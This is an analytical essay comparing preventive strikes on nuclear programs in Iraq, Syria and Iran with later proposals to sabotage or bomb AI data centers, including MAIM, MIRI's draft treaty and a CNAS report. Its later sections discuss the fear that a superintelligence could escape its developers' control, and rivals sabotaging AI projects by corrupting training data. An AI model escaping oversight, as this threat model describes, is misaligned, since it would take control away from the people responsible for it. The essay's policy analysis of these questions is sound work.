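Inspectors should normally check uranium this highly enriched every month. Since June 2025 Iran has not let them into any of the bombed sites, and in the three months before the November 2026 Board meeting they inspected only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. If they return, they will have to compare what they find with Iran's account of what happened to the rest of the uranium, and a shortfall of about a tenth could be enough for one bomb.

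The attack also prevented an inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant. The agency also reported "regular vehicular activity" near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran is believed to keep much of its enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association presumes that the agency fears Iran is moving some of this uranium toward the new plant.

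Iran said that month that it could not discuss inspections while Trump kept threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its program, and asked the IAEA to keep what it learned confidential. Iran still professed a "firm commitment" to resume inspections when conditions allowed. Its fear of being bombed again is reasonable, but the safeguards agreement still obliges it to let inspectors in. Secrecy also gives Iran bargaining power, whether or not it is building anything.

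The attacks set back Iran's capacity to enrich uranium on a large scale. It is much less certain that they lengthened the time Iran would need to make a first bomb, and they almost certainly shortened the warning other governments would get. Before June 2025, inspectors would probably have noticed within weeks if Iran had diverted its declared stockpile, but now they might not notice at all. Their monitoring had never been complete, as the late declaration of the Isfahan plant shows, but it covered the material that mattered most.

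Without inspections, it is also easier to argue for another attack, as it was with Iraq after the inspectors left in 1998. When Waltz told the Council in March 2026 that Iran was trying to rebuild its nuclear program, no inspector had been inside the bombed plants to confirm or contradict him.

### From bombing plants to changing the government

The June strikes could destroy centrifuges, but not Iran's knowledge or its wish to have a nuclear program. Keeping Iran from rebuilding the program would require either an agreement with inspections or an Iranian government that did not want one. The bombing had made an agreement harder to reach, and Shea's letter had cast doubt on the value of any agreement by portraying Iran's government as one whose word nobody should believe.

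That reasoning made regime change attractive, but the timing depended more on opportunity. Iran's air defenses were weak, and its government had just killed thousands of its own citizens. In January, American forces had captured Venezuela's president in a quick raid, and Just Security argues that Trump hoped to repeat that success. According to reports it cites, the attack began on 28 February because there was a chance to kill Khamenei.

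D'Alessandra doubts that regime change was the main American aim. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied that it was the goal, American forces mostly hit military targets, and Trump said he might work with someone from inside the regime. Israeli leaders, by contrast, vowed to continue until the government collapsed. But American intelligence supported the strike that killed Khamenei, and on the same day Trump told Iranians to take over their government. These actions went far beyond a strike on nuclear plants, whatever Trump's main aim was.

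The outlaw label's role is clearer in the legal argument than in the decision to attack. Waltz called Iran a "uniquely dangerous actor" and said that any judgment of how imminent the threat was had to consider its "consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct". Past attacks on Americans can help show whether more are coming, but Iran's treatment of protesters cannot show that it was about to attack another country. By including domestic conduct, Waltz used the government's character in place of evidence about its plans, much as the Bush administration had done with Iraq.

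But American presidents had called Iran an outlaw since 1985 without bombing its nuclear plants, so the label alone cannot explain why Trump did. It also didn't settle policy afterward. Less than four months after urging Iranians to overthrow the Islamic Republic, Trump's administration signed the June memorandum with its government, now led by Khamenei's son Mojtaba.

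## What the nuclear cases have in common and where they differ

Foreign attacks destroyed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and none of these countries is known to have a nuclear weapon. Governments also considered attacking the nuclear programs of China, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa but did not, and all six countries built the bomb. Some of these countries were much easier to attack than others, so the contrast is weaker evidence that force works than it seems. The table compares these countries and adds South Korea, which dropped a weapons program in the 1970s under American pressure. For countries that were not attacked, the "Method" column lists what other governments considered or did instead.

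| Program | Power and allies | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Outlaw label beforehand | Noncompliance finding beforehand | Method | Reaction abroad | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Regional power, no protector | Member, under inspection | Disputed | None | Israeli air raid | Unanimous UN condemnation | Loss of the reactor; larger secret program |
| Iraq, 2003 | Weak after war and sanctions, no protector | Member with a record of cheating | Yes | Yes, 1991 | American-led invasion | Wide opposition | None; the program had ended in 1991 |
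| Syria, 2007 | Weaker than Israel, allied with Iran | Member hiding a reactor | Intermittent | None | Israeli air raid | Near silence | Loss of the reactor; no known rebuilding |
| Iran, 2007–2020 | Regional power, no protector | Member | Yes | Yes, 2005 | Malware and killings | Little protest | Months of delay in enrichment; unclear for warhead work |
| Iran, 2025 | Regional power, no protector | Member | Yes | Yes, one day before | Bombing and killings | Some Western support | Heavy damage to enrichment plants |
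| Iran, 2026 | Weaker after the 2025 war, no protector | Member | Yes | Yes, 2025 | Wider bombing; killing of the supreme leader | Less Western support, no UN condemnation | Unknown for lack of inspections |
| China, 1963–64 | Major power, estranged from Moscow | Not yet written | Similar language | None | American bombing or sabotage | No attack | Test in 1964 |
| Israel, 1967 | Strong army, friendly with Washington | Not yet written | Only from its enemies | None | Egyptian strike | No attack | Undeclared arsenal |
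| South Africa, 1970s | Regional power, isolated | Nonmember | For apartheid | None | Soviet strike | No attack | Small arsenal, later dismantled |
| Pakistan, 1982–87 | Weaker than India, American partner | Nonmember | No | None | Indian air raid | No attack | Tests in 1998 |
| India, 1984 | Stronger than Pakistan, Soviet partner | Nonmember | No | None | Pakistani strike | No attack | Tests in 1974 and 1998 |
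| North Korea, 1994 | Poor but able to shell Seoul, allied with China | Member | Yes | Yes, 1993 | American air raid | No attack | Freeze until 2002; test in 2006 |
| South Korea, 1970s | Under American protection | Member from 1975 | No | None | American pressure | No attack | End of the program |

None of the three attacked countries had a nuclear-armed protector, and all of them belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Of the six countries that built the bomb, only North Korea belonged to the treaty while it was working on one.

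Alliances fit the outcomes better than the outlaw label does. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, count more than two dozen states that have had a nuclear program with a military component and study sixteen in detail. Their chapters group these into four adversaries, eight loose allies and four close allies. Iraq and Iran are the only two of the sixteen whose plants foreign aircraft bombed before they had a weapon, and both are in the chapter on adversaries. However, Horschig notes in *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* that weak states under another country's nuclear protection remain vulnerable to attack if they start a program, while stronger ones can shield theirs.

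A state that already has nuclear weapons can still be attacked. Fuhrmann points out that Soviet leaders seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear plants in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, long after Israel had acquired nuclear weapons, but the missiles missed.

### When governments attack or think about it

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear sites of a country without nuclear weapons. They counted a strike as seriously considered only if a leader or cabinet-level official authorized force, asked another government to help, or argued for a strike in private deliberations.

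Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical analysis found three conditions that made a state more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking: an earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target, and divergent foreign policy interests. The estimate for violent conflict was almost three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Another team later reran their code on the same data and got the same estimate.

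Two of the study's three conditions describe hostility between countries, and the third, autocracy, is close to what officials mean when they talk about a regime's nature. The study did not test the outlaw label itself. Every country attacked while it lacked nuclear weapons was undemocratic, even though four democracies, Australia, Britain, France and India, also considered building the bomb or built it. Fuhrmann argues that legislatures and courts restrain democratic leaders, so other governments fear their weapons less. But Australia, Britain and France were also American allies, which makes it hard to separate the effect of democracy from that of alliance. Algeria was authoritarian, had no relations with Israel and may have wanted a bomb, but Israel did not attack its reactors. Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the absence of any major war between the two countries.

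Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the risk of retaliation nor the risk of international condemnation deterred attacks. The records on China, Pakistan and North Korea suggest otherwise, since officials in all three cases cited such risks as reasons to hold back. These records are better evidence on this point because Fuhrmann and Kreps count only one peacetime strike in the period they studied, the Osirak raid, which is far too few to show what restrains governments in peacetime. Including near-attacks adds cases, but it counts the American plan to bomb Yongbyon as willingness to strike, even though fear of a war in Korea helped stop it.

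In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their earlier results to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They thought an attack was less likely than the press implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. They were wrong about the outcome, but their reasoning held up fairly well, since Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly in 2024, before Israel bombed Iran's nuclear plants.

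### Leaders who judged the same program differently

Whitlark's *All Options on the Table* uses archives to compare American presidents and Israeli prime ministers who faced nuclear programs in China, North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan and Syria. It focuses on what individual leaders believed, because a country's enemies and type of government usually change too slowly to explain why one president plans an attack and the next does not.

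*Article Review 91 on "Nuclear Beliefs"* (Volpe 2018) explains the theory as set out in an earlier article. Leaders take office with views about how dangerous the spread of nuclear weapons is and how well deterrence works. Those views affect whether they consider force, meaning that they assign national security staff to the question and ask for feasibility studies, and how they weigh its costs and benefits. Kennedy was pessimistic and had his officials study attacks on China. Johnson thought the United States could manage a nuclear-armed China, and his administration dropped those options. China was hostile under both presidents and its reputation in Washington hardly changed, so the language officials used about it cannot account for the difference.

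Whitlark lists five presidents who did not consider force against a clear nuclear threat: Truman with the Soviet Union, Johnson with China, Carter with Pakistan, George H. W. Bush with North Korea, and George W. Bush with Syria. The Syrian case is hard to accept, since Bush's advisers debated attacking the reactor and Bush wrote that bombing it would have been militarily straightforward. Volpe finds the evidence compelling overall but also sees "a few historical anomalies" in the Johnson case. The theory is more convincing about whether a leader leaned toward or against force than about whether he considered it at all.

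### A numerical example

In bargaining models, a state decides whether to attack by comparing its expected losses from attacking and from waiting. Suppose two hostile states are dividing territory and influence worth 100 points. If the weaker state gets the bomb, it can demand more, and the stronger state will lose 30 points. The weaker state's nuclear program has an 80 percent chance of success if left alone, so the stronger state's expected loss from waiting is 24 points.

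An attack would do the stronger state 15 points of harm, counting lives, money and condemnation. It would also cut the program's chance of success to 10 percent, leaving a further expected loss of 3 points. The total expected loss is therefore 18 points for attacking and 24 for waiting, so a government that cared only about these numbers would attack. Changing one or two assumptions can make waiting the better choice.

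| Assumptions | Cost of waiting | Cost of attacking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 24 | 18 | Attack |
| Attack leaves a 40 percent chance of success | 24 | 27 | Wait |
| Retaliation raises the cost of war to 40 | 24 | 43 | Wait |
| Only a 50 percent chance that the program exists | 12 | 16.5 | Wait |
| 50 percent chance, and a bomb would cost 50 points | 20 | 17.5 | Attack |
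| 50 percent chance, and war costs only 10 points | 12 | 11.5 | Attack |

North Korea in 1994 resembles the case with heavy retaliation. The last two rows show how an outlaw label could matter without any new evidence about the program. It could persuade leaders that this particular government's bomb would do more damage, or that other countries would object less to an attack.

A stronger state and a weaker rival could both avoid the losses of war if the rival promised not to build a bomb and the stronger state could trust the promise. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) shows why secrecy gets in the way. If the stronger state could see everything, a rival that expected to be attacked for starting a program would not start one, and there would be no war. If the rival can hide its work, it may try to finish a weapon before anyone can react. The stronger state knows this and may strike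 on inconclusive evidence. The 2003 Iraq war fits this logic, except that inspectors were in the country at the time, reducing the uncertainty. The theory also helps explain why the loss of inspections in Iran makes another war more likely.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) replaces the single decision with a series, in which the stronger state gets imperfect reports on the program and repeatedly chooses whether to attack or wait. While the bomb is far off, waiting makes sense because the program may stall and make war unnecessary. The state therefore attacks only when the bomb seems close, and sometimes does so by mistake because its information is poor. Bas and Coe assume that the two sides cannot agree on a deal to stop the program, so their model is of little help with cases such as the 1994 and 2015 agreements.

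Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* describes an analysis of 219 cases drawn from earlier research. In peacetime, attacks occurred in about 6 percent of cases where the program was estimated to be less than four years from success, and in 1.9 percent where it seemed further away. States were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the closer cases. Sobek, Foster and Robison found that unfinished nuclear weapons programs make armed conflict more likely. Closeness to a bomb thus seems to make states much more likely to consider an attack, though about 94 percent of the closer cases passed without one.

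This model depends on how close the attacker believes the target is to having a bomb. Begin predicted that Iraq would have several bombs within four years, while the technical evidence on Osirak pointed to a much slower route. The attack fits the model under Begin's estimate but fits poorly under most others.

### Whether attacks delay the bomb

In a second study, published in 2011, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks delayed nuclear programs slightly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because aircraft often missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. In 1991, for example, American planners had never heard of some of Iraq's nuclear plants. The finding that peacetime attacks cause delay rests mostly on Osirak and Al Kibar, and historians dispute whether the Osirak raid caused any useful delay.

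The successful strikes came well before the target could have built a weapon, which is also when the legal case for attacking is weakest. A government that waits until the danger is plain will probably face more sites that are better hidden. The scholars made this argument about Iran in 2012, noting that its program was dispersed, might include secret plants and relied little on foreign suppliers. The 2025 strikes damaged Iran's enrichment plants more than their skepticism suggested, but the missing uranium is the kind of problem they had in mind.

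Attacks can also hinder a nuclear program indirectly. Fuhrmann and Kreps write that a strike sometimes "stigmatized" a program and made foreign suppliers less willing to support it, citing France's refusal to rebuild Osirak. In that case the stigma followed the bombing rather than helping to bring it about.

### What the outlaw label adds

The outlaw label does not seem to have determined which states were attacked. North Korea had the label and was not attacked, Iraq was attacked in 1981 without agreement that it was an outlaw, and Syria moved on and off the lists of such states. Past violence, a program that seemed close to success and a tolerable risk of retaliation predict the attacks better. As with Kennedy and China, beliefs about a regime's character may have helped lead governments to consider an attack, but they mattered much less in deciding whether to carry it out.

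The case is stronger that the label widened attacks once governments had decided to use force. Israel's strikes on Osirak and Al Kibar had limited aims and left both governments in place. The attacks that went furthest, on Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2026, followed decades in which American officials had described those governments as dangerous by nature. Officials who see the government itself as the problem have little reason to stop at destroying a reactor. But there are only two such cases, and the United States, which led or joined both, had the power to attack on a scale that Israel could not have matched in 1981. American strikes on Iran in June 2025 stayed limited despite the same label, so the label can at most have made a wider war easier to choose.

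The outlaw label hardly swayed foreign governments, as their reactions to the wars on Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2026 showed. Treaty violations, secrecy, the attacker's influence and whether a war was already under way explain more of the variation in their responses. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, American aircraft destroyed two working reactors at the same Iraqi research center that Israel had bombed ten years earlier, and no government is known to have complained to the UN or the IAEA. Many governments by then regarded Iraq as an outlaw, but the Security Council had also authorized the war.

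Both readings of the label are therefore partly right. Officials usually applied it to governments with violent records, as its defenders say. But governments with similar records were treated differently, and in Iraq in 2003 the label made it easier to accept weak evidence as strong. Neither reading explains the choice of targets as well as the simpler idea that governments attack hostile programs when they can reach them and bear the consequences.

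### The case for unequal treatment

A defender of these attacks can admit all this and still say that unequal treatment is right, because some governments are more dangerous with nuclear weapons than others and the world is safer with fewer nuclear states. On this view, preventing one dangerous state from getting the bomb is worthwhile even if others were not stopped, just as arresting one armed robber is worthwhile when another has escaped.

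The benefit of keeping a state from getting the bomb depends heavily on how dangerous that state would be, as some invented numbers illustrate. If each nuclear state had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of starting a nuclear war, the chance of at least one such war in fifty years would be 36 percent with nine nuclear states and 39 percent with ten. If the tenth were ten times as dangerous as the others, the chance would be 61 percent. So while nine remain, preventing a tenth does fairly little good unless its government is unusually reckless, in which case it could do a great deal.

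So the defense depends on being able to tell in advance which governments are reckless. Fuhrmann and Kreps think fears about authoritarian states with the bomb "tend to be overblown". China became more cautious than American officials had expected, and North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons in the two decades since its first test. Fuhrmann also cites a study of more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, which found that nuclear-armed states were no better than others at making adversaries comply. These findings weaken the argument that nuclear states can blackmail others. They are less reassuring about nuclear war, which can be rare for eighty years and still be likely enough to worry about.

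Israel is the easiest of the spared states to defend on these terms because it is a democracy that has never openly tested a nuclear weapon or used one. Still, fear of an Israeli arsenal was one reason Iraq wanted its own. India is also a democracy, but the device it tested in 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use, and the test pushed Pakistan to speed up its nuclear program.

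Pakistan is much harder to defend, given its military coups and A. Q. Khan's sales of enrichment technology. In 1999, a year after Pakistan tested its bomb, its troops crossed into Indian-held territory at Kargil and started a small war. If the aim was to have fewer nuclear states and to keep the bomb from dangerous governments, Pakistan warranted more attention in the 1980s than Iraq did, but Washington valued Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

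Bombing Kahuta might have started a war between India and Pakistan, and a government should not make things worse for the sake of consistency, so there was good reason to leave Pakistan alone. But this means that a country's risk of being attacked depends as much on its friends and its ability to hit back as on its conduct. The states targeted under such a rule have little reason to accept it as fair, even if it is prudent for the states that enforce it.

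The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a better basis for treating countries differently, since Iraq, Syria and Iran had agreed not to build nuclear weapons and India, Israel and Pakistan had not. Other governments may reasonably punish a country that breaks that promise, but the treaty does not provide for bombing as the punishment. A rule that exposes only signatories to attack also gives countries a reason not to join.

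The United States also responds differently to the same behavior when it comes from a friend. In early 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said his country would "introduce tactical nuclear weapons or build them" if the North Korean threat grew. Horschig describes the American response that April, which included a promised visit by a nuclear-armed submarine and a new joint group for nuclear planning. Washington had good reason to respond this way, because South Korea feared North Korea and the United States could offer protection. Iran's leaders feared the United States and Israel, and no promise from either could have reassured them in the same way, especially after the bombing.

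## Proposals to sabotage or bomb AI projects

Since 2023, several writers on AI policy have proposed that governments prepare to sabotage or bomb data centers, the buildings where companies train and run AI on specialized chips. The most alarmed of them fear that a superintelligence might escape its developers' control and kill people without anyone having ordered it to, whereas a nuclear weapon does harm only if someone decides to use it. If they are right, a friendly democracy's project is as dangerous as an outlaw state's.

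### Yudkowsky's essay of 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the idea of bombing AI projects famous in an essay for *Time* in March 2023. He expected a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. He wanted an international agreement to halt large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips anyway, others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. He later explained that he meant conventional strikes by governments enforcing an agreement, not a nuclear first strike or violence by individuals.

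In that phrase, "rogue" describes a building that exceeds a limit that applies to everyone. But the country in his example had never accepted the limit. The essay also did not specify who would judge the evidence or when an attack would have to stop.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Two years later Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google), and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that a state whose rival is close to superintelligence has a strong reason to disable the rival's project first, because the rival could either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate everyone else. Once each great power knows that the others will do this, none gains by racing. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after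 the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. The means it lists range from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers, though it considers such strikes probably unnecessary.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) threatens to stop a project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody can see. Kennedy's 1963 plans against China's nuclear program are therefore a closer precedent for MAIM than Cold War deterrence is. There is little record of preventive attacks between nuclear powers. The Soviet Union considered one against China in 1969 but did not carry it out.

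Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a separate policy for what they called rogue actors, chiefly terrorists. The threat of sabotage would hardly deter a group with no data center to lose, so they wanted governments to keep the means of building dangerous AI out of its hands. They proposed that governments track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, stop smuggling, and guard the files that contain a trained model. They expected the United States and China to cooperate on this, since both have reason to fear terrorists.

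### Detection, red lines and escalation

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* recasts the argument for MAIM as three claims leading to two conclusions. This breakdown is useful because MAIM depends on several conditions all holding. For instance, a state must learn in time that its rival is close to ASI, it must be willing and able to stop the project, and the rival must expect this and give up rather than hide the work or fight. If each of these had an independent 70 percent chance, all three would hold about 34 percent of the time.

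The hardest part of stopping a rival's AI project may be learning about it in time. A satellite can photograph a data center but cannot show whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model, and a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm that needs no new building. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, relies on espionage to fill the gap and also suggests inspections, perhaps carried out by AI so that companies can keep their secrets. Spies could probably establish that a large project exists, but they would find it much harder to judge how close it is to success. Begin badly misjudged how close Iraq was to a bomb, even though Osirak was a single building under inspection.

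Critics also ask what exactly would trigger an attack. The main concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster than people can follow. But companies automate research gradually, so there may be no particular day on which one crosses the line. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, answered later in 2025 that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear lines. That is true of the Cold War, but the vague lines of that period mostly concerned acts that both sides would have recognized, such as an invasion.

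The most serious objection is that an attack on a nuclear-armed country could start a war. To reduce that risk, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that rivals agree beforehand on how they would interpret each step from espionage to bombing, and that they build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. It also proposes that governments have ways of disabling a project without bombs. These measures would lower the risk, but they also make an attack easier to contemplate. If sabotage delayed a project by only months, as it did at Natanz, the attacker would have to keep repeating it against a rival that was now looking for it.

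*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organization RAND, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest game, which is played once, both countries' economies grow most if they cooperate, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. To see why with invented payoffs, suppose each country gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4 and the rival gets 0. Each country then scores higher by sabotaging, whatever the other does.

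If the game repeats and each side would answer a single betrayal with permanent sabotage, cooperation is in each side's interest as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. But a race to superintelligence may not repeat. If the first country to succeed wins for good, there is no later round in which to punish it. The fear of such a permanent win makes MAIM seem necessary, but it also makes threats alone less likely to keep the peace.

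### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full legal text for the sort of ban he had called for. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the advance of AI, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to control a superintelligence. They concede that neither government is worried enough to sign such a treaty now.

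The treaty would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model, below 10²² | No approval needed |
| Training a new model, 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, on site |
| Training a new model, above 10²⁴ | Banned |
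| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach the lowest limit and about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The ban is strict by present standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took three times the permitted amount of computation, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. The ban would still allow people to use those models.

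Parties to the treaty would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s into declared buildings open to inspection. Only parties could own or operate chips that, if unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence, or obtain the machines for making those chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promises its members peaceful nuclear energy, but a country that stayed out of the AI treaty would also lose much of the hardware for ordinary AI.

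The draft also bans some research, because better algorithms would undermine any fixed limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after four years a training run barely above the lowest limit could match one that needs 10²⁴ operations today. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might extend crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence. That would at least create a crime for which those researchers could be tried, whereas Iran's nuclear scientists had broken no international criminal law.

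### The Executive Council

The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, and perhaps the only ones for a time. Scher and colleagues say it could expand to other states with significant power or influence over AI. The Council would act only by unanimous agreement, and it would appoint the head of the technical body that runs the inspections. Any Council member could also veto that body's decisions. In an emergency, the head could tighten the limits on training immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

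These rules would give the two countries a great deal of power over everyone else. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Only the Council could amend the treaty, though other parties could make recommendations. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the Council's unanimous approval, so either country could block an inspection of itself. To compensate, each would run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learned.

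Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as realistic, arguing that no treaty could work without both countries and that a small council can move quickly. They want speed so that disputes are settled before anyone resorts to force. A party accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the treaty calls Protective Actions.

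### Article XII, clause by clause

Article XII sets out when a party may use sabotage or force.

| Clause | Provision |
|---|---|
| 1 | Invokes self-defense under the UN Charter, which "may require pre-emptive actions" because the danger is so large and fast |
| 2 | Lets any party act on "credible evidence" that someone, inside or outside the treaty, is breaking its limits to build superintelligence or is about to; the action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and except in emergencies must follow steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council |
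| 3 | Permits cyber operations, seizure of chips, and military action against AI hardware and facilities |
| 4 | Requires parties to minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements" |
| 5 | Rules out conquest, regime change, taking resources and wider military aims |
| 6 | Requires a public statement, as soon as security permits, of the purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping |
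| 7 | Ends the action when the coalition certifies that the work has stopped, when the target gives up or destroys the equipment, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed |
| 8 | Forbids other parties to retaliate or to treat a qualifying action as aggression |
| 9 | Requires the Executive Council to review each action and allows it to penalize a party that misused the article |

Scher and colleagues note that arms control treaties usually leave such threats unspoken. They spell theirs out partly to strengthen deterrence and partly to attach limits to them. In the nuclear cases, Clause 5 would have forbidden an attacker from trying to overthrow a government, which Trump urged Iranians to do in February 2026. Clause 6 would have required Israel to explain its raid on Syria, though a government running an operation like Stuxnet could argue that security did not yet permit a statement.

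The limits on evidence are weaker. A party may attack without the Council's permission if it judges the evidence credible, and the Council reviews the attack afterward. Under an earlier article, any AI development that exceeds the treaty's limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so an attacker would have to show that a large unapproved training run was taking place, but not what it was for. The Security Council put a similar burden on Iraq in 1991, but only after Iraq had lost a war and agreed to the terms. Here the presumption would also cover countries that had not agreed to it.

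The requirement of proportionality might do little to restrain attackers. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. Suppose an attacker thought there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that a particular cluster would produce a superintelligence, and a 10 percent chance that the superintelligence would kill all eight billion people. The expected toll would be 80,000 deaths, more than most air raids would cause, so an attacker who accepted this arithmetic could justify bombing on very poor evidence.

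The draft cites as precedents Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Scher and colleagues caution that precedent shows a measure is feasible, not that it works. These examples are more worrying than that caveat suggests, because inspectors lost access after both bombing campaigns, for almost four years in Iraq and ever since June 2025 at Iran's bombed plants. Under clause 7 the coalition is supposed to certify that the dangerous work has stopped, which would be hard in a country that had expelled its inspectors.

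Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in a few known buildings, partly because these are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. A government that expected an attack would want to disperse and hide its chips, as several did with their nuclear plants after the Osirak raid. The draft mentions a less violent option, in which American and Chinese officials install switches in each other's clusters that can permanently shut them down.

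The MIRI draft allows attacks on both members and outsiders, so unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it does not reward countries for staying outside. A party may leave on twelve months' notice, but it must first give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it can still be attacked if it tries to build a superintelligence.

### What the CNAS report recommended

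In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes was concerned mainly with the balance of power between the United States and China, though he listed loss of control among the dangers. He took no position on whether AGI was coming and asked what the two governments would face if it did.

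None of the report's nine recommendations calls for bombing. The closest is for the government to hold a "scenario exercise" to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes also recommended opening diplomatic channels with China, and he doubted that AGI would automatically give either country dominance.

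*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage from the report on how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and another noting that conventional munitions can destroy data centers. Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, but the report considers both a world in which the United States is ahead and one in which China is, so the same reasoning could lead China to attack American data centers. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French technology site Developpez.com, reports that Stokes called military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war.

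A week after publication, Stokes went further, telling an online audience that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. The Chinese-language news site 华侨网, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), reported the remark under a headline calling the idea utterly reckless. It also quoted William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who warned that a strike could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. The site noted, however, that a think tank's report is not American policy.

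Headlines left out most of the qualifications. The title of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, turned an option that Stokes had asked officials to study into an instruction. This exaggeration could itself have effects if Chinese officials read it as a sign of American intentions. Planning for an attack can also influence policy. Kennedy's officials, too, began by asking for studies, which helped persuade the government not to attack China. Stokes's exercise might do the same, provided the people running it are free to conclude that no strike would be worth the risk.

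### The law on attacking an AI project

No international rule currently prohibits building a superintelligence. A government that bombed another country's data center to stop such a project would be using force, and in most cases committing an armed attack, even if a private company owned the building. The attacked country could then lawfully use force in self-defense. A cyber operation that wrecked equipment on a large scale would probably also be a use of force, which is how the *Tallinn Manual* classifies Stuxnet.

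Sabotage that corrupts data and breaks nothing is harder to classify. Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, two former US Army lawyers, took up the question in *Attacking Big Data*, a study of sabotage in the race for AI. A model depends on the data that its developers use to train it, so a rival could do serious harm without damaging a single machine. Three rules might apply:

- The ban on force can cover sabotage that wrecks equipment, but a model that simply performs worse than its makers hoped is a doubtful case.
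- The ban on intervention covers coercion in matters that each state may decide for itself, which include its technology policy. Some lawyers doubt that an operation can coerce a government that does not know about it, while others think it is enough to take away the government's control.
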